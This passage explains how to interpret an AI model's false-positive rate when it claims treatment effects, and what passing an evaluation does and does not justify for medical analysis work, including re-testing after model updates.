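If only one treatment in five works, 1,000 questions include 200 treatments that work and 800 that don't. If Model B claims effects at the same rates as before, it will make 72 true claims and 32 false ones, so only 69% of its claims will be true. The doctor should then stop acting on them unless other evidence supports them. Model B's rate of false claims is also uncertain, because four in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 10%.

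A pass would justify using the model for work that resembles the test and that someone will check. The model could draft an analysis for an epidemiologist, look for fatal errors in a study's design, or help a researcher decide which effects are worth testing in a trial. At Netflix, the person who requests an analysis remains accountable for it and can rerun every step.

Passing the test wouldn't justify letting the model tell patients to start or stop a drug without review, or using its estimate in place of a trial that could be done. It would be weak evidence of how well the model handles a different kind of treatment or a hospital whose records work differently. It also wouldn't rule out unmeasured confounding in a new study. If the model passed by matching experts, it could repeat their mistakes, as it would with the digoxin records.

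A pass also applies only to the model version and tools the examiner tested. After an update, the examiner can rerun the private cases and compare the two versions on each one, which takes fewer cases than testing the new version from scratch.
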